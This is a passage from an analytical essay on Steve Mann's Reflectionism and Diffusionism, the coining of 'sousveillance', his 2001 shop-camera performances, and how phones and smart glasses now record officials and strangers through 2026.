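A few volunteers could not put cameras everywhere, so Mann wanted to make WearCam a product that people would buy for other reasons. It might help them see better, find their way, or remember names and faces, which would be especially useful to people with poor sight or memory. He expected the objection that selling the camera would tame it, as companies often turn a protest into merchandise. His reply is the equation

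Diffusionism = détournement³

The camera on the customer's body is a détournement of surveillance. Commerce then takes over the customer's camera, which is a détournement of that détournement. Diffusionism takes over commerce in turn, using mass production to spread the cameras. Expressing this repetition as an exponent is a joke, but the plan is serious. It depends on people who buy a camera to help them remember names also using it to hold officials to account. Mann does not explain why a company that sold millions of these cameras would let the wearers control the pictures.

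### Symmetry and the power to do harm

Diffusionism is based on Mann's contrast between the police state and the small town, where the residents can watch the sheriff too. In the thesis, he adds that crime brought cameras to big cities, and that they spread to small towns as they became cheaper. He thought wearable computers could make a city more like the old small town by showing the wearer information about each person they met. The writer David Bollier quotes a later essay in which Mann still appeals to the days of the sheriff.

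Mann combines symmetry, which means equal disclosure, with his rule that scrutiny should grow with a person's power to do harm. The two differ, because under the rule the police should disclose more than shoppers do. On Mann's plot of personal against collective disclosure, the rule would put a good society on the opposite side of the diagonal from the police state, not on the diagonal itself.

Wearable cameras do not follow the rule very closely, because they film whoever is in front of the wearer, which in a shop usually means a clerk. They follow it best where somebody has direct physical power over the wearer. Most of Mann's examples in the thesis are of this kind: elderly people in nursing homes, children with abusive teachers or priests, and suspects in jail. He suggests making it a crime to interfere with someone's wearable camera, and a human rights violation to deny anyone the right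 to record their own treatment. People in these situations have far more to gain from a camera than a shopper does, but their cameras would also be the easiest to take away.

### Whether the strategies fit together

Acquisitional privacy is an objection to being recorded, and Diffusionism would lead to much more recording. Mann knew that the two strategies have conflicting aims. A table in the thesis describes Reflectionism as a way to make people oppose ubiquitous surveillance cameras and Diffusionism as a way to make them accept ubiquitous cameras.

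Mann gives his reason in the same table. Reflectionism addresses the loss of self-ownership, while Diffusionism addresses the imbalance of power. If the cameras are coming anyway, the public can at least have some of them. Diffusionism is therefore a reasonable fallback, but it protects only half of what Mann set out to defend. A clerk he films has as much right to self-ownership as he does, and so does any customer who happens to be standing behind the clerk.

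The strategies could also conflict when pursued together, as Mann did. A Maybe Camera disturbs staff because customers do not normally wear cameras. If Diffusionism succeeded, wearing one would be normal, and the performance would lose most of its effect.

After a conference in 2005, the columnist Annalee Newitz wrote in *Free the Cameras* that many privacy campaigners hated Mann for the same reasons they hated surveillance cameras, since he recorded everything. Newitz liked him, but agreed that he "embodies the very problem he wants to solve". The privacy scholar Roger Clarke treats recording from a camera on someone's head as a form of surveillance. On that view, Diffusionism changes who carries out surveillance but doesn't reduce it.

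In a partly humorous manifesto in the thesis, Mann answers that a worn camera can film only when somebody is present. He admits that worn cameras reduce privacy slightly. But a person alone in a toilet stall or fitting room knows that no worn camera is filming, but cannot tell whether a camera in the wall is. Mann thinks a society that banned fixed cameras and let everyone wear a camera might be more private than his own.

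This is a convincing reply about hidden cameras in locker rooms. It is weaker for places where people expect company, because a recording differs from a glance. Fortune's *Will your clothing spy on you* (2014) quotes a critic of total surveillance who points out that recordings last indefinitely and that people can put them to new uses. The critic's example is a same-sex kiss in public by someone who is just coming out. Several passers-by may see it without much consequence, but the couple might not risk it if a passer-by could be recording.

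Mann's own equipment weakens the answer further. A worn camera needs a wearer in the room, but his sent its pictures to viewers who could be anywhere, and the person he was talking to could not see or count those viewers. The comparison also depends on the ban on fixed cameras, which he did not expect. In the same manifesto he writes that video surveillance "will always be upon us" and that its owners will probably keep the upper hand. In that case worn cameras would be added to the ones in the ceiling, and a customer alone in a fitting room would still have to wonder whether there was a camera in the wall.

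## From the two strategies to sousveillance

The word "sousveillance" does not appear in the *Leonardo* paper. Mann coined it from the French *surveillance*, replacing *sur* ("over") with *sous* ("under"), and later accounts date it to 1998, 2001 or 2003. The case for 1998 is weak. Some writers seem to have chosen that date because the paper, published that year, already contains the idea. A diagram in Mann's *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* has the word beside the credit "S. Mann, 1998", but that article is much later and he could have relabelled an old drawing.

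Good evidence dates the word "sousveillance" to 2001. The earliest use found by Word Spy, a website about new words, is Mann's announcement that his new book, *Cyborg*, introduces "the notion of sousveillance". That November the Ottawa Citizen printed an explanation, evidently Mann's, which is reproduced in A Way with Words' *sousveillance*. It says that a taxi's camera puts the passenger under surveillance, while a passenger who photographs the driver is engaged in sousveillance. On 24 December a coalition of artists, scientists and others declared a "World Sousveillance Day", according to another entry from A Way with Words. The newsletter Exolymph credits the word to an academic paper of 2003, which is too late, although that paper did give it a proper definition. The Oxford English Dictionary added the word in 2021, according to MIT Media Lab's *New words list June 2021* (2021).

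### What the 2003 paper added

In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) present sousveillance as a form of Reflectionism that involves "individuals using tools to observe the organizational observer". Jason Nolan and the sociologist Barry Wellman were Mann's colleagues at the University of Toronto. Reflectionism was mainly meant to make a manager see what he was doing. Sousveillance is also meant to give people data about those who watch them, so the recording matters even if the manager learns nothing.

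Their best-known example is George Holliday's 1991 camcorder video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. Holliday was recording officials using force, not mirroring anything, and the video was not about the police filming King. The example fits the literal meaning of "sousveillance", watching from below, better than it fits the definition.

The American Civil Liberties Union wanted binding rules on when cameras could run, how long anyone could keep the images and who could see them. Mann and colleagues did not simply ask for such rules because, they argue, regulation is "as much pacifier as solution", since outside bodies would still control the information. This is a fair complaint about enforcement, but a customer with a camera has no control over the shop's recordings either.

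The paper's other new term is coveillance, which means people of equal standing watching one another, as when one citizen films another in the street. The distinction is useful because Mann's earlier diagram showed only individuals and organisations, and a worn camera mostly films other individuals.

A year later, Mann made the term "sousveillance" much broader. *"Sousveillance": Inverse Surveillance in Multimedia Imaging* (Mann, 2004) separates hierarchical sousveillance, such as citizens photographing police, from personal sousveillance, in which people record their own experience from eye level, such as a parent filming a baby's first steps. Under this definition, sousveillance increases whenever people buy cameras, even if officials become no more accountable.

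Wellman's field, sociology, also supplied a method. Harold Garfinkel studied unspoken rules by breaking them and watching how people reacted. This method suited shops because their rule against photography was often unspoken. Mann and colleagues write that many large stores object to photography, but that they had never seen a sign forbidding it. A performance could therefore show who enforced the rule and what excuses would persuade them to waive it.

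### The five performances of 2001

Mann and his students carried out the performances in a major shopping district of a large English-speaking Canadian city.

| Performance | Equipment | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|
| One | A backpack projector throws live video of passers-by onto the pavement, with a company's web address | People take it for advertising and ask what the wearer is selling |
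| Two | The same projector, fed by a hidden night-vision camera | People search for the camera, often amused; shopping malls are less friendly |
| Three | An added head-mounted camera that clicks and flashes every 19 seconds | Staff object, but often relent if the wearer seems to have no control over it |
| Four | Worn domes like those on shop ceilings, and screens playing earlier hidden-camera footage of staff | Staff often tolerate the filming if another authority seems to require it |
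| Five | Domes presented as fashion goods, with a glossy brochure | The conversation varies with the size of the dome |

Mann had argued that taking someone's likeness is a kind of theft, but most of the people whose likeness he took in the street performances did not seem to feel robbed. Young people queuing for dance clubs liked the projector when it showed products and disliked it when it showed art or satire. Passers-by rarely objected to appearing in marketing, and even approved of advertisements that used their own live images.

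In the shops, the performers tried different excuses. When someone objected to the flashing camera, one wearer said loudly into a headset to a distant boss, "They seem to be objecting to having their pictures taken." According to Mann and colleagues, the negative reaction then disappeared. Other wearers said that the camera had jammed, or that they were under contract to take pictures. For the footage in Performance Four, performers had asked staff what the ceiling domes were, and in one shop they were told temperature sensors. In a variant of Performance Five, people entered a shop one after another with larger and larger domes until somebody complained.

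If staff disliked seeing themselves on a screen, the performers sometimes offered to cover it with paper while the camera kept recording. The staff's responses could have shown whether they minded being recorded or only seeing themselves on the screen, but "Reflectionism and Diffusionism" does not report them.

### Will not, may not, cannot

The main finding is that the outcome depends on whether the wearer appears free to stop taking pictures. If he *will not* stop, the situation escalates. If he *may not* stop, because a contract requires the pictures, it stays neutral. If he *cannot* stop, because he has no controls or the device does not come off, staff usually accept the situation.

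Mann had put himself in the "may not" position with *My Manager*, where he blamed an absent superior for his cameras. The "cannot" position began with the skull cap he had grown his hair through. For Performance Three, he used eyeglasses screwed to a frame on the wearer's head.

The finding supports one of the paper's predictions, that staff would object more to a challenge to their authority than to the filming. The flashing camera took a picture every 19 seconds whether or not the wearer had a boss, so if the pictures had been the main problem, the excuse should have made little difference.

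Mann and colleagues compare this with the experiments of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The comparison is loose, because Milgram's subjects obeyed orders themselves, while the shop staff excused somebody else for obeying. A simpler explanation is that a guard can tell a defiant customer to put his camera away, but can do little about a device screwed to the customer's head. The guard may have let the matter go to avoid a struggle, or because he thought the apparatus was a medical aid.

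The paper describes the method as self-empowerment, yet the wearer gets to film by appearing to have no choice. In several of the performances, this appearance was false. Someone who says plainly that customers have a right to record gets the worst reception.

### Problems with the evidence

Hundreds of people took part in or directly watched each performance, but the paper does not report the number of objections, the number of shops visited, or how often each excuse worked. Mann designed the equipment and the performances and carried them out with his students, so the performers were reporting on their own success. The paper's one extended testimony comes from a performer, Jennifer Marchand, who found the experience "refreshing" and hard, and saw employees huddle to discuss what to do. All the performances took place in one city, and a footnote in the paper suggests that Canadians may defer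 to authority more than Americans do and that it would be interesting to repeat the work elsewhere.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It says that acceptance occurred only in Performance Four, when both sides were working for distant organisations, but the account of Performance Three says that most surveillance staff did not object once the wearer explained that he was not in control. The summary assigns the "will not, may not, cannot" pattern to Performance Four, although the paper first describes it under Performance Three. The opening list of expectations links the common ground between organisations to Performance Five. The performances probably overlapped in practice and were misnumbered in places, but a reader cannot tell which excuse went with which equipment.

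The claim that objections were strongest in places with the most cameras, such as casinos and jewellery shops, has a similar weakness. Mann repeated it in 2004 as a discovery about institutions. But casinos and jewellers have more to lose to thieves than most shops, which could explain both the cameras and the wary staff.

Near the end, Mann and colleagues raise a doubt about the whole project. If everybody watches everybody, they write, the result may "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure", because monitoring becomes normal and data collection universal. They contrast this with the novelist William Gibson's remark that surveillance would be neutralised if everyone were surveilling it. They do not choose between the two views, although diffusionism depends on Gibson being right.

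### Excuses, a shop walk and a fight in Paris

Mann published his theory of excuses as *Existential Technology* in the same year. *Leonardo* had received the manuscript in March 2001, before he finished that year's performances, so he may have seen in them what he expected to see. The paper argues that an outside force can make a person "bound to freedom". Before visiting a casino in July 2000, Mann asked his wife to choose whether to press the record key and not tell him. He then unplugged the controls of his eyewear and padlocked the computer without keeping the padlock key, so he could not say whether he was filming. The casino stopped the film crew that had come with him, but he kept wandering around.

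Another of his devices was a briefcase that anyone except Mann could open. An official who wanted to search it had to submit to a search himself by giving two thumbprints, which the case transmitted to a remote archive.

*Surveillance Works Both Ways* (Zetter, 2005) is an outside observer's account of the shop method in use. In April 2005, about two dozen people from a privacy conference followed Mann through a Seattle shopping mall. Some carried cameras. Others wore conference bags with a dark plastic dome on one side, and a few of the domes hid wireless webcams that sent video to the conference lobby. The organisers would not say which. This was a group version of the Maybe Camera, and the staff reacted much as the 2003 paper would suggest. At the pen shop Mont Blanc, a guard stopped the photography. Staff at the Gap said competitors might copy the clothing displays. A manager at the department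 store Nordstrom objected to the hand-held cameras because they would disturb customers, but did not mind the domes.

Zetter calls the Nordstrom manager's distinction illogical. It makes some sense if the manager was concerned about how customers felt, although Zetter also saw that the domes unnerved passers-by. Zetter's report is more useful than Mann's own accounts because a journalist chose what to record, but it covers one afternoon's walk and a handful of shops.

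Seeming unable to stop did not always protect Mann. He writes that guards at the Art Gallery of Ontario pushed him out without first asking him to leave, and that the chief curator later mentioned possible copyright infringement. In *McVeillance* (2012), Mann says that three McDonald's employees in Paris physically assaulted him on 1 July 2012 because he was wearing his computerised eyeglass, which he describes as a seeing aid. If his side of the dispute is accurate, the most hostile response was to an assistive device, even though relying on one should come close to being unable to stop.

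He used the incident to give totalitarian surveillance a new name, "McVeillance", and a formula:

M = S / s

Here S is the number of surveillance cameras and s the number of sousveillance cameras. In Mann's example, a restaurant with eight cameras of its own and two customers with cameras has an M of 8/2 = 4. If forty customers had phones, M would fall to 8/40 = 0.2, in the customers' favor, even though the restaurant could still make them put the phones away and would still keep its own recordings. The formula leaves out who may use the cameras and who controls the pictures, the issues that have caused Diffusionism the most trouble.

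### Officials on camera

Phones spread cameras as widely as Diffusionism required, and sooner than glasses did. Michigan Public's *Bystander videos have long shaped public opinion of police violence* (2026) traces the change from Holliday's single camcorder to the several phones and digital cameras that filmed a transit officer killing Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis killed Renee Good and then Alex Pretti. Bystanders filmed both killings from several angles. A YouGov poll found that 70 per cent of Americans had seen video of Good's death.

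Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told the broadcaster that the recordings made the administration's first version of events impossible to sustain. Copies spread across social media within hours, so no agent could have removed the record by seizing a phone. An ordinary phone can now send footage elsewhere, as Mann's radio link did.

An obvious camera, even with many others around it, is not a reliable deterrent. According to Nieman Reports' *Navigating Hostile Terrain at Home*, Pretti was recording agents with his phone before he went to help a woman they had knocked down, and two of them then shot him. This was less than three weeks after video of Good's death had spread across the country, and the agents had good reason to think they were on camera. This one case cannot show how many other agents held back because of the phones.

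Officials also did not accept that they were accountable. Tech Policy Press' *How ICE Will Spy on Protesters* reports that Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, claimed that merely filming immigration agents was an act of violence, and that the department elsewhere called it "doxing" (exposing someone's private details) or obstruction of justice. In the 1990s, Mann had listed treating the critic as a suspect among the shops' defences. A shop could throw him out, but the department threatened prosecution, even though filming police is a constitutional right in the United States.

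Video also has little effect unless someone is willing to act on it. The officers who beat King won acquittals despite Holliday's tape. Tech Policy Press' *Documenting Terror on the Streets of Minneapolis* discusses the journalist Chris Mills Rodrigo's argument that documenting raids is "only half the accountability battle". Experts interviewed by Michigan Public say that short clips leave out what happened before, that viewers interpret ambiguous scenes according to what they already believe, and that AI-generated fakes may lead people to stop trusting video at all.

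### Camera glasses and other people

Smart glasses come closer to what Mann had in mind. Collins (2026), in *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me*, cites sales of more than seven million pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025. As Mann predicted, people buy them for reasons that have little to do with shop cameras.

Much of the reported trouble involves strangers. Collins describes two Harvard students who in 2024 combined the glasses with a face-search engine and public databases, and found the names, workplaces and home addresses of people they met. CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026) reports that French prosecutors are investigating videos of women filmed without their knowledge. Under the 2003 definitions this looks like coveillance, since nobody involved is an official. But the people filmed can't see the camera or its pictures, as they could in the coveillance of Performance One.

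Camera glasses do create the uncertainty Mann wanted. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of wearers and bystanders, notes that people near camera glasses tend to assume they are recording all the time and lack the cues to interpret or contest it. *Black Mirror?* (2026), on public reactions to AI cameras that log daily life, cites earlier studies in which ambiguity about what a device can do affected whether people accepted it. Mann aimed the Maybe Camera at guards, but it affects anyone who sees it, and most people who meet a stranger in camera glasses are not guards.

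In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) takes a more favourable view of the glasses and regards the calls for bans as part of a familiar panic about new technology. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, would use existing laws and a general federal privacy law against misuse. Existing laws are less help to people who never find out they were recorded. The glasses have the helpful uses Mann hoped for, and *Mind the Gap* lists medical assistance, navigation and learning.

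Some institutions have reacted as the shops in Mann's performances did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* that New York has banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts. Courts have better reasons than bookstores to forbid cameras, since they have jurors and witnesses to protect. Meta has made the recording light on its smart glasses harder to tamper with, and is also testing a version whose sensors are always on.

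### Who holds the recordings

Mann controlled his own software and chose where his pictures went, but few buyers of camera glasses do both. Meta, which has about 76 per cent of the world market according to CIVICUS Lens, decides how the recording light works and what the software can do. Diffusionism was supposed to take over mass production for the public's purposes, but one manufacturer has most of the influence over the result.

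Authorities have also adopted worn cameras. In February 2026 Noem began requiring body cameras for Homeland Security officers on the ground in Minnesota. Medill on the Hill's *Dems want ICE to wear body cameras* (2026) describes the research on whether such cameras change police conduct as mixed. Officers wear their cameras, as Mann did, but their own agency normally keeps the footage. In January, Minnesota's governor had urged residents to film federal agents to build a database of evidence for future prosecutions. This was filming from below, but a state government requested it for use against the federal government.

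Two Florida sheriff's offices have bought Meta's glasses, according to *Florida cops are quietly using Meta smart glasses* (DeLuca, 2026). In North Carolina, a Border Patrol agent wore a pair with the recording light on during a raid, despite a ban on recording with personal devices, as 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta's Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* shows. In August 2026, an official memo warned Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents not to wear Meta glasses at work, according to *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns* (Bell, 2026). But ICE also plans to develop its own pair, which would supplement the app its officers use to identify people by their faces, according to 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*.

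The phones that protesters use to film these officers can also add to commercial records of where the protesters have been. An article in The Conversation on the Good shooting describes smartphones as closely tied to the wider surveillance system. According to The Fulcrum, Homeland Security buys personal data from brokers and uses a tool called Webloc, which can trace the movements of mobile devices across a city or neighbourhood.
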